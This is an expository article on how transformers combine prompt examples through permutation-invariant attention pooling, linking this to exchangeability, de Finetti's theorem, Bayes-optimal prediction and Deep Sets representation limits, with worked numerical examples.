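# In-context learning as symmetric pooling: how transformers combine the examples in a prompt

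## What does it mean that a transformer pools over its context?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a task from examples in its input, while its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay as they are. Large language models are the familiar case. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the term in their paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. One of their illustrations, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, is a translation task:

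```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The right continuation is *fromage*. Each English word with its translation is an example, a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. The last line holds the query, a new input whose label the model must predict. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in its input. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model, changes the weights and usually takes thousands of labelled examples. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without any examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Only the text in front of the question changed between the three tests. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one from its training data.

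To turn a varying number of examples into a single prediction, the network must combine them somewhere. Pooling means combining the representations of many examples into one vector (a list of numbers) by a sum or a weighted average. GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers, which pool in a component called attention. On its own, attention is a sum, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the examples. One account of in-context learning builds on this property and treats the prompt as a set of examples whose order doesn't matter.

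### Tokens, layers and one attention head

A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

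A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part applies the same small network to each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) points out that tokens interact only through a sum, which is why the symmetry of the sum carries over to the whole network.

To see the sum, suppose that each example occupies exactly one token, whose vector $e_i$ contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and that the query is one more token $e_q$ with a blank where the label would go. (Ordinary text looks nothing like this, a problem that comes back below.) Attention runs in several parallel units, the heads. Following Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, one head computes the query's output in these steps:

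1. It multiplies the query's token by a learned matrix to get a query vector, $q = W_Q e_q$.
2. It multiplies each example by two other learned matrices to get a key vector, $k_i = W_K e_i$, and a value vector, $v_i = W_V e_i$.
3. It scores each example by the inner product of query vector and key vector, $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}$. Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the division keeps the scores from growing with that length.
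4. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. This is the softmax.
5. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

In one line, with $n$ examples:

$$o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The head then multiplies $o$ by an output matrix and adds the result to the query's residual stream, as does every other head in the layer. Most transformers also include the query's own token in the sum. Reordering the examples doesn't change that token's term, so leaving it out doesn't affect the argument.

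One warning about words. Every token has a query vector, including the tokens of the examples. Only one token is the query.

### Why the order of the terms drops out

Suppose three examples have scores 0, ln 2 and 0, and values 1, 3 and 5. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4, so the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The output is 1/4 + 3/2 + 5/4 = 3. If the middle example moves to the front, the scores become ln 2, 0 and 0, the values become 3, 1 and 5, and the output is 3/2 + 1/4 + 5/4 = 3. The output is the same for all six orders because each example keeps its score and value when it moves, so the sum of weighted values and the sum in the denominator of the weights contain the same terms.

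Symmetric pooling does not require equal weights. The plain average of 1, 3 and 5 is also 3, which can obscure the difference. If the example with value 5 has a score of ln 2 and the other two have a score of 0, the output rises to 3.5, whatever the order. A weight may depend on an example's content and how well that content matches the query, but not on the example's position.

The mathematics is elementary, and *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (Sadek and Yilmaz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof, written in the proof language Lean. It shows that softmax-weighted pooling gives the same result when the rows are reordered, for any number of rows and any rule that scores each row separately. In the paper's test case, the rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, −1), with scores 0, 0.2 and 0.5, pool to about (2.057, 1.353) in any order. The theorem assumes exact real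 numbers, but computers round as they add, so reordering the rows can change the last digits of the result.

Two simplified kinds of attention recur in the theory. Uniform attention gives every example the same weight. Setting the query and key matrices to zero produces it: all scores are then 0, every weight is $1/n$, and pooling is plain averaging. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, build their whole model this way,

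$$M = \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i, y_i),\; x_q\right)$$

where one network, $\phi$, encodes each example and another, $\rho$, takes the average together with the query's input $x_q$ and produces the prediction. They justify the choice by the exchangeability of their examples, meaning that the data are equally probable in every order.

Linear attention removes the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights, so each weight is the inner product of the query vector and a key vector. The weights can then be negative and need not sum to one. If the scores 0, ln 2 and 0 were the weights on 1, 3 and 5, the output would be 3 ln 2, about 2.08, again regardless of order. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses linear attention because its update can match a step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training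 a network.

### Invariance, equivariance and many layers

In a transformer, each example has an output too, because it has its own query vector and receives its own weighted sum. Unlike the query's output, these outputs move when the examples are reordered. If the peppermint example moves from second place to first, its output also moves to first place but is otherwise unchanged.

A function is permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs doesn't change its output. It is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes attention as invariant for a given token and equivariant for the whole input.

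The proof of equivariance takes a few lines, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets it out in matrix form. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that $PX$ has the same rows as $X$ in a new order. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the matrices of query, key and value vectors, let $S = QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ be the scores and $A = \mathrm{softmax}(S)$ the weights, with the softmax taken along each row. The output of attention is $AV$. Now feed in $PX$:

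- The three matrices become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$.
- The scores become $(PQ)(PK)^\top/\sqrt{d_k} = PSP^\top$, which is the old table of scores with its rows and its columns both reordered.
- The softmax divides each entry's exponential by the total of its row, and that total ignores order, so the weights become $PAP^\top$.
- The output becomes $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix.

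The cancellation in the last step is the earlier observation in another notation: every weight still meets its own value.

A single head is not a transformer, though, and the theorem of Sadek and Yilmaz stops at a single act of pooling. If an earlier layer has already mixed the examples, they note, that layer needs its own argument. Kossen and colleagues had supplied one in *Self-Attention Between Datapoints* (2021), having failed to find a proof in the literature even though earlier work relied on the result. Their argument goes piece by piece. The feed-forward network and the normalisation step act on each row alone, so they are equivariant. Adding a layer's output to the residual stream is a sum of two equivariant functions, and such a sum is equivariant. And if $f$ and $g$ are both equivariant, then so is one applied after the other:

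$$f(g(PX)) = f(P\,g(X)) = P\,f(g(X))$$

The network repeats this in every layer. From the second layer onward, an example's vector already contains information about the other examples, so its weight may depend on the rest of the set as well as on its own content, but still not on its position.

The last step is to get an invariant prediction from the equivariant stack. In *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction*, Fifty, Leskovec and Thrun (2023) built a transformer that predicts a property of one molecule from a handful of measured ones. Each example is a single vector that joins the molecule's encoding to its label's encoding. The query has a special "unknown" label in the same slot, so the network can identify it without information about position. The prediction depends only on the query's final vector. Reordering the input changes that vector's position in the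 output but not its value, so reading it from the new position gives the same prediction.

### Masks and positions

All of this assumes full attention, in which all examples can attend to one another. Most language models instead use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These models are trained to predict the next token at every position, and without the mask they could attend to the token they have to predict. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores for later tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, write the mask as a matrix added to the scores. For full attention the matrix is all zeros, and for causal attention it has −∞ above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

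*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai et al., 2019) proved that attention with a causal mask is not permutation-equivariant. Suppose the examples again have values 1, 3 and 5, attention is uniform, and each layer's output replaces the old vector instead of being added to it, which keeps the arithmetic short. In the first layer, the example with value 1 attends only to itself and stays at 1. The next averages 1 and 3 to get 2, and the last averages all three to get 3. In the second layer, the query averages these results and gets (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. With the examples in reverse order, the first layer gives 5, 4 and 3, and the query gets 4. Under full attention, every example would leave the first layer as 3, and the query would get 3 in either order. The mask makes the query depend on the order only from the second layer on, because in the first layer the query, which comes last, attends directly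 to every original value.

The other source of order is the positional encoding, information about a token's place in the sequence that designers deliberately add to the token or to the attention scores. Vaswani and colleagues add to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines of the position number, at many different wavelengths. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also describes designs that use the distance between two tokens to compute the attention score. Suppose that an encoding raises the score of the last example by ln 2. If the scores before this increase are 0, ln 2 and 0, the values 1, 3, 5 now give a pooled value of 3.4, and the order 5, 3, 1 gives 2.6.

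Transformers need some positional signal to handle language. According to a theorem in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026), a transformer without one is permutation-equivariant through all its layers, so it cannot solve any task that requires treating a sequence and its reordering differently. The causal mask must count as a positional signal for the theorem to be consistent with the result of Tsai and colleagues. This is reasonable, since *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that successfully trained causal transformers without positional encodings.

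### The pooling view and its conditions

On the pooling view, then, a transformer handles its prompt as a set of examples. Each attention head adds to the query a weighted sum over that set, with weights that depend on content and never on place. Further layers repeat the operation on the updated examples, and the prediction at the end is a symmetric function of the examples, whatever the values of the weights that training has found. This is exactly true under three conditions:

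- each example occupies one token;
- there is no positional encoding;
- there is no causal mask between examples.

The least obvious condition is that each example must be a single token. If inputs and labels sit in separate tokens and nothing marks position, the translation prompt is a bag containing *sea otter*, *peppermint*, *loutre de mer* and *menthe poivrée*. Swapping the two French phrases makes both translations wrong but leaves the bag unchanged, so the prediction for *cheese* can't change either. The symmetry is too strong, because it discards the pairing of inputs with labels as well as the order of the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer can merge each input with the label next to it, producing the one-token examples that the theory requires, but their construction uses positional encodings.

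On one synthetic classification task, removing positional encodings barely changed a transformer's accuracy. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports 78.3% accuracy for a small transformer trained to learn in context, and 78.2% for the same design without positional encodings. Freezing the attention weights, so that the model could not learn which examples to count as similar to the query, reduced accuracy to 49.6%, no better than guessing. So this task required weights that respond to content and did not require positions. The paper interprets the first comparison as confirmation that the model treats its context as a set. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model that has positional encodings may still use them, even if another model does equally well without them.

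The difference between what a network cannot do and what it only tends not to do is a difference in inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training data (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), separates restriction biases, which rule out some functions entirely, from soft biases, which allow every function but favour some. Under the three conditions, order invariance is a restriction bias: no setting of the weights can make a prediction depend on the order of the examples. A standard language model such as GPT-3 spreads each example over several tokens and has positional encodings and a causal mask, so for a model like that, order invariance can be a soft bias at most. Measurements of how much predictions change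 when the same examples are reordered show that this bias is often weak.

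## Why should a prediction not depend on the order of the examples?

A network can safely ignore the order of its examples only if the order carries no information about the task. Suppose someone builds the translation prompt by picking word pairs at random from a dictionary. *Peppermint* could just as well have come before *sea otter*, so its place in the list doesn't help in translating *cheese*. Statisticians call such examples exchangeable, and they can prove that the best possible prediction from them is the same for every order.

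### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

In symbols, with $z_i$ for the pair $(x_i, y_i)$, exchangeability means that every order is equally probable:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, z_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. But exchangeable variables can also be correlated, as *Deep de Finetti* (2023) notes. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The chance of heads is 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 after one head, because a head is evidence that the coin favours heads. The tosses are correlated only because each one gives evidence about the coin's bias.

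De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. Such a sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random, kept it hidden, and then drawn every item independently from it:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden distribution, and the prior $p(\theta)$ gives the probabilities with which it was drawn. For the coin, $\theta$ is the chance of heads. In general, the hidden distribution is the limit of the observed frequencies, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states as part of the theorem. De Finetti proved the theorem for yes-or-no data. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Hewitt, Savage and others extended it to spaces general enough to include input-label pairs.

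An exchangeable sequence is guaranteed to be a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws only if it is infinite, or can be extended without end and stay exchangeable. For example, an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws can produce them, because any mixture that gives red some chance on a single draw also gives two reds in a row some chance, and the urn has only one red ball.

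In in-context learning, the hidden distribution is the task. Wakayama and Suzuki generate their prompts by drawing a type of task, such as linear regression, then a function of that type, then independent inputs, and adding independent noise to the function's values. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, assuming that the order of the examples is irrelevant, however many there are, implies a hidden task with a prior over it. This assumption is about the process that generates the examples and doesn't depend on the network.

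### Why the Bayes predictor ignores order

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each possible task once the examples are known:

$$p(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)$$

Reordering the examples reorders the factors but doesn't change their product. The posterior therefore depends only on the multiset of examples, the collection in which repeats count but order doesn't. The Bayes predictor uses the examples only through the posterior, so it also depends only on the multiset. Under squared error, for instance, the predictor is the posterior mean of the function's value at the query.

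For the coin, suppose three tosses gave two heads and one tail. With a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, and the chance of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^2(1-\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\, d\theta} = \frac{1/20}{1/12} = \frac{3}{5}.$$

Calculating one toss at a time gives the same answer. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the chance of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The order HHT therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. HTH has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and THH has the same probability. The forecasts after the first and second tosses depend on the order, but after the third toss the chance of another head is 3/5 in all three cases.

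The symmetry still holds when the prompt might come from several types of task. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the Bayes predictor is then a weighted average of the best predictions for each type. Each weight depends on how probable the examples are under that type, which is again an integral over a product.

However, a model can ignore the order of its context at every step and still describe data that are not exchangeable. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, give an example with three binary outcomes, which can be treated as coin tosses. The first two tosses are independent, with a 2/3 chance of heads. The third comes up tails with a probability equal to the share of heads so far. Swapping the first two tosses never changes the forecast for the third, yet HHT has probability 4/9, while HTH and THH have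 1/9 each. Exchangeability also requires that, before each toss, the expected forecast for the following toss equal the forecast for the toss itself. In this model, after one head, the chance of tails is 1/3 for the second toss but 5/6 for the third. The difference matters for models that generate whole sequences of examples. For a single prediction from given examples, the Bayes predictor's symmetry requires only that the prediction not depend on their order.

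### What averaging over orders does to any predictor

So far the argument covers only the best predictor, and a trained network is usually not that. A second result applies to any predictor $M$, however poor. Run it on all $n!$ orders of the same examples and average the outputs:

$$S[M] = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} M_\pi$$

where $M_\pi$ is the prediction for order $\pi$. This is the symmetrised version of $M$. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves that symmetrisation keeps a predictor's mean and cannot raise its variance. His subject is a family of networks, usually transformers, that train on simulated data sets and then receive a real data set as context. Wakayama and Suzuki prove the companion result for squared error. On exchangeable data, all three claims have short proofs:

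- **Mean.** Reordered examples have the same distribution as the originals, so every $M_\pi$ has the same mean, and their average has it too.
- **Variance.** Every $M_\pi$ also has the same variance, $v$. The variance of their average is $v$ times the average correlation between them, and no correlation exceeds 1.
- **Squared error.** Fix a prompt and let $t$ be the true value. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance to $t$ is the squared distance from their mean to $t$, plus their variance:

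$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi (t - M_\pi)^2 = (t - S[M])^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\pi(M_\pi)$$

When we average both sides over prompts, the left side becomes the expected error of $M$, because exchangeability gives every $M_\pi$ the same expected error as $M$. The right side becomes the expected error of $S[M]$ plus the average variance of the predictions across orders. Wakayama and Suzuki need only the inequality that $S[M]$ has no greater expected error than $M$, which they get from the convexity of the square. The identity also shows that, on exchangeable data, averaging over orders reduces the expected error by exactly this variance, which measures the model's sensitivity to order.

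One predictor uses only the last of three coin tosses and puts the chance of heads at 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. The errors below are squared differences between the predicted and true chances of heads, averaged over all coins and all tosses.

| Predictor | HHT | HTH | THH | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last toss only | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| Last toss only, averaged over orders | 5/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 7/162 ≈ 0.043 |
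| Bayes predictor | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 |
| Always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |

Averaging removes a little over a fifth of the error but doesn't reach the Bayes predictor, because it doesn't change the mean. The averaged predictions are still too cautious for strongly biased coins.

The last row illustrates a caveat from Nagler. A predictor that ignores the examples and gives every label the same probability is symmetric but learns nothing. Here it does worse than the predictor that depends on order. Symmetry can improve a predictor that already learns, but the learning has to come from other properties, which Nagler analyses through bias and variance.

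Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove the principle more generally, for any convex loss and any group of transformations that leaves the data's distribution unchanged, such as rotations of an image. The proof does not cover accuracy, the usual score for language models, because accuracy is not a convex loss, and averaging can lower it. Suppose that on a task with two labels, two thirds of the orders give the right label a probability of 0.55 and the rest give it 0.1. A random order is then right two times in three, but the average probability is 0.4, so the averaged predictor is always wrong on this prompt.

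Exact averaging also takes a lot of computation. Ten examples have 3,628,800 orders, and each needs its own run of the network. In practice one would average over a random sample of orders, an approximation that Lyle and colleagues also analyse. A permutation-invariant network needs only one run. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that a theorist can consider only permutation-invariant models without giving up the optimum, and they say the same of models that pool by plain averaging. The second claim requires, in addition to symmetry, that the pooled average retain everything about the examples that the Bayes predictor uses.

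### From exchangeable tokens to attention

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, use de Finetti's theorem to explain attention, applying it to the tokens within one input instead of to examples. Their models are BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words, and ViT, which classifies images cut into patches. In both, each token includes its positional encoding, so shuffling the tokens loses no information, just as shuffling numbered pages loses none. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the tokens as exchangeable, and the theorem yields a hidden variable $z$, which they describe as the "concept" of the input, such as the meaning of a paragraph. To predict a blanked-out word, a model infers $z$ from the visible tokens and then the word from $z$.

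The step to attention is a regression. Each token supplies a covariate $c$ and a response $r$, which the hidden variable links by $r = z\,\phi(c) + \text{noise}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed map to a space of features and $z$ is linear with a Gaussian prior. The blank has a known covariate and an unknown response. If the tokens' covariates are the key vectors, their responses the value vectors and the blank's covariate the query vector $q$, the posterior mean of the missing response is

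$$V^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g(q)$$

The vector $g(q)$ holds the similarity of each key vector to $q$, the matrix $G$ holds the similarities of the key vectors to one another, and $\lambda$ reflects the noise. Softmax attention has the same form, except that it divides $g(q)$ by the sum of its entries instead of multiplying it by the inverse matrix. Softmax therefore counts ten nearly identical tokens ten times over, whereas the inverse matrix corrects for this redundancy.

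Zhang and colleagues show that the two versions have the same limit, up to a constant factor, as the number of tokens grows. The limit is the conditional mean, which is the average of the value vectors among tokens whose key vector equals the query vector $q$. When key and query vectors have length one, the softmax weight falls off like a bell curve with the distance between them. Attention therefore takes a local average of the value vectors of tokens whose keys are near $q$, which is a standard way to estimate a conditional mean.

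Much of the argument depends on two premises. The first is that the tokens are exchangeable. If they are always listed in reading order, the first token always has position 1, so the list is exchangeable only if we treat the order of listing as random. Even then, each position occurs exactly once, like the balls in the urn, so the theorem holds only approximately, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for finite sequences in general. The second premise is that the local average converges to the true conditional mean. This ordinarily requires the bell curve to narrow as data accumulate, but the softmax in their result has a fixed width.

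Zhang and colleagues analyze only encoder models, which use full attention, and set aside decoder models such as GPT-3, which generate text from left to right. In decoder models, the causal mask means that shuffling the list of tokens changes the result even if every token carries its position. The argument also doesn't show that an encoder's prediction is independent of the order of examples in a prompt, because swapping two examples gives their tokens new positional encodings, so the model receives a different set of tokens.

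### When order carries information

If the task changes from one example to the next, the examples are no longer exchangeable. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) studies linear regression in which the weights drift, $w_i = \gamma w_{i-1} + e_i$, where $e_i$ is random and $\gamma$ is at most 1. In one dimension, each example gives the current weight exactly, because $w_i = y_i / x_i$, and older examples add nothing. With $\gamma = 1$ and every input equal to 1, the Bayes predictor outputs 5 after the labels 1, 3, 5 and 1 after the labels 5, 3, 1. Plain linear attention makes the same prediction for both orders. Qin and colleagues prove that a gated version, which multiplies an example's contribution by a constant factor for every step back in the prompt, achieves lower error.

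Order also matters when the rule changes abruptly. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on sequences in which the rule switches partway through. The model has to infer where the switch happened, and shuffling the examples would remove that information. On synthetic regression and simple dynamical systems, their transformers matched the best possible baselines.

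Wakayama and Suzuki also consider prompts in which someone chooses each input based on earlier results. These examples are not exchangeable, but the Bayes predictor can still ignore their order if each choice depends only on the earlier examples. The choice then multiplies the posterior weight of every possible task by the same factor, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. Order matters when the person choosing has information about the task that the model lacks.

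In a curriculum, the order of the examples can carry information. Suppose a teacher knows a threshold that the learner considers equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 8. The teacher shows that 2 lies below the threshold and 8 above it, always starting with the clearer example, the one further from the threshold. If the teacher shows 2 first, the threshold must lie between 5 and 8, and the best estimate is 6.5. If the teacher shows 8 first, it must lie between 2 and 5, and the best estimate is 3.5. The two prompts contain the same examples but imply opposite labels for the query 5.

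Examples can also depend on one another directly, as when each label influences the next. Wakayama and Suzuki note that the Bayes predictor can then depend on order, but they regard exchangeable prompts as a standard case because people often sample their examples at random. This is a reasonable description of the prompts, but the Bayes predictor depends on the distribution that the model learned from. A language model learns mostly from running text, where each sentence depends on earlier ones. For such a model, the best prediction may depend on the order of the examples even if the writer of the prompt shuffled them, because nothing in the prompt indicates that they were shuffled.

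## What can a pooled summary of the examples represent?

A network that pools its examples discards their order, which doesn't hurt the prediction if the examples are exchangeable. But pooling also replaces a list of any length with one fixed-length vector, which could discard information needed for the prediction. How much is lost depends on the length of the vector and on whether the network sums or averages the examples.

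### The Deep Sets theorem

The standard model of pooling comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. With the query included, it is the uniform-attention model of Wakayama and Suzuki with a sum in place of the average:

$$f = \rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i, y_i),\; x_q\right)$$

Every function of this form is permutation-invariant. Conversely, Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function has the Deep Sets form for some $\phi$ and $\rho$ when the examples come from a countable collection. A collection is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with all pairs of text strings.

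*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Let $\phi$ send example number $c$ to $4^{-c}$, so that each example has its own digit position in base 4. Examples 1 and 3 then add up to 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, and no other set of distinct examples has this total. Because the sum identifies the set, $\rho$ can map it to the value of $f$ for that set. The code $\phi$ doesn't depend on $f$, so the same sum works for every query.

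Repeated examples break this code, because four copies of example 2 add up to 4/16, the same as one copy of example 1. Using the logarithm of the $c$-th prime number as the code avoids this problem, because the sum is then the logarithm of a product of primes, and every whole number has only one prime factorization.

Both codes leave all the work to $\rho$, which has to unpack a single number of unlimited precision. Linear regression has a much more practical summary. Suppose $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights $w$ have a standard normal prior. The examples affect the posterior through the squared errors, which expand to

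$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 = \sum_i y_i^2 - 2\, w^\top \sum_i x_i y_i + w^\top \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big) w$$

The first term doesn't involve $w$, so all that matters is $\sum x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum x_i y_i$. We can therefore set $\phi(x, y) = (xx^\top, xy)$ and let $\rho$ compute the posterior mean of the weights,

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i x_i y_i,$$

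and multiply it by the query. With one input dimension, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), the two sums are 5 and 12. The posterior mean is 12/6 = 2, and the prediction for the query 3 is 6. With ten input dimensions the summary has 65 distinct numbers, whether the prompt contains five examples or five thousand.

Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Zaheer and colleagues note that many standard Bayesian models have one made up of a sum over the data and the number of data points. For the coin in the previous section, these are the number of heads and the number of tosses. The number of tosses is also a sum, since each toss adds 1 to it.

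### How wide the summary must be

Some tasks have no short summary that a neural network can compute. Neural networks compute continuous functions, but the code $4^{-c}$ is not continuous when the examples are numbers, because two almost equal numbers can get very different codes. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that with continuous $\phi$ and $\rho$, a sum with $N$ entries cannot represent every continuous symmetric function of $M$ real numbers when $N$ is smaller than $M$.

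For example, the maximum of $M$ numbers cannot be computed from an $N$-dimensional sum when $N < M$ and $\phi$ is continuous. Suppose that some $\phi$ and $\rho$ did compute it, and that two sets have the same sum. Their maxima must then be equal. If we subtract $\phi$ of that maximum from both sums, the remaining elements again have equal sums, so their maxima are equal too. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical. The sum would therefore map different increasing lists of $M$ numbers to different points in $N$ dimensions, but no continuous function can do this when $N < M$, by a theorem of topology.

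When each element is a single number, $M$ entries are enough. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the sums $s_1 = a + b$ and $s_2 = a^2 + b^2$ determine the larger number, which is $(s_1 + \sqrt{2s_2 - s_1^2})/2$. For 3 and 5, the sums are 8 and 34, and the formula gives 5.

The limit still applies when the network only has to approximate the function. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, show that if the summary is one entry too short, then for some functions made of flat pieces the network's worst-case error is no better than if it always answered 0. For examples that are vectors, *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) proves that a summary whose length is polynomial in the number of examples and their dimension is enough, but leaves open whether a shorter one would be.

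These bounds apply to a network that must be able to represent any symmetric function, not to one that only has to solve a task with a short sufficient statistic, such as linear regression in a few dimensions.

### Letting examples interact before pooling

In Deep Sets, $\phi$ encodes each example without access to the others. Wagstaff and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a network that judges whether a set of ingredients would make a good meal. The encodings can record the properties of garlic and of vanilla, but $\rho$ must compute from their sum that they clash. Attention makes this easier because it compares elements in pairs.

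Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, built a network for sets on this principle. It consists of attention layers without positional encodings, in which the elements attend to one another, followed by a final attention step that pools them using a learned query vector. One test was to count the different characters in a set of 6 to 10 images of handwriting:

| Before pooling | Pooling | Accuracy |
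|---|---|---|
| Each image encoded separately | Average | 43.8% |
| Each image encoded separately | Learned attention | 45.7% |
| Images attend to one another | Average | 56.6% |
| Images attend to one another | Learned attention | 60.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the interaction, and a small case suggests why. If the images show the characters A, A and B, attention can give each image the share of the set that shows its own character, which is 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A plain average is then enough to count the different characters, because the inverses of these shares are 3/2, 3/2 and 3, and their average is 2.

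Lee and colleagues got different results on other tasks. For clustering points, attention in the pooling step mattered more than interaction before it. For recognising objects from clouds of 1,000 or 5,000 points, averaging worked better than attention as the final step.

### Sums, averages and a context written twice

The number of different characters stays the same if every image appears twice, so a network can compute it from proportions alone. Most predictions from noisy data also depend on the amount of data, because twice as much evidence should move the estimate further from the prior.

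Take regression in one dimension again, with prior $N(0, 1)$ for the weight and noise variance 1, and a single example (1, 2). The posterior mean is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observed slope of 2. If a second, independent measurement also gives (1, 2), both sums double and the posterior mean rises to 4/(2 + 1) = 4/3. The averages don't change:

| Copies of (1, 2) | Sums of $x^2$ and $xy$ | Averages of $x^2$ and $xy$ | Posterior mean |
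|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 and 20 | 1 and 2 | 20/11 ≈ 1.82 |
| 20 | 20 and 40 | 1 and 2 | 40/21 ≈ 1.90 |

A network that averages must give the same answer in every row. No choice of $\phi$ helps, since the average of two copies of a vector is that vector. The cost is largest for short prompts. Doubling one example moves the posterior mean by 0.33, but doubling ten moves it by less than 0.09. (If the second line of the prompt is only a pasted copy of the first, it adds no evidence, and the right estimate is still 1.)

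According to *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), an average captures the proportions of the elements but not their number, though averages are as powerful as sums when elements rarely repeat. Noisy labels in regression almost never repeat exactly, but the number of examples can still be hard to recover from an average. For instance, the examples (1, 2) and (1, 2.001) together have almost the same average as (1, 2) alone, while the best estimates are about 1.33 for the pair and 1 for the single example. To get both right, $\rho$ would have to return these different estimates for nearly identical inputs.

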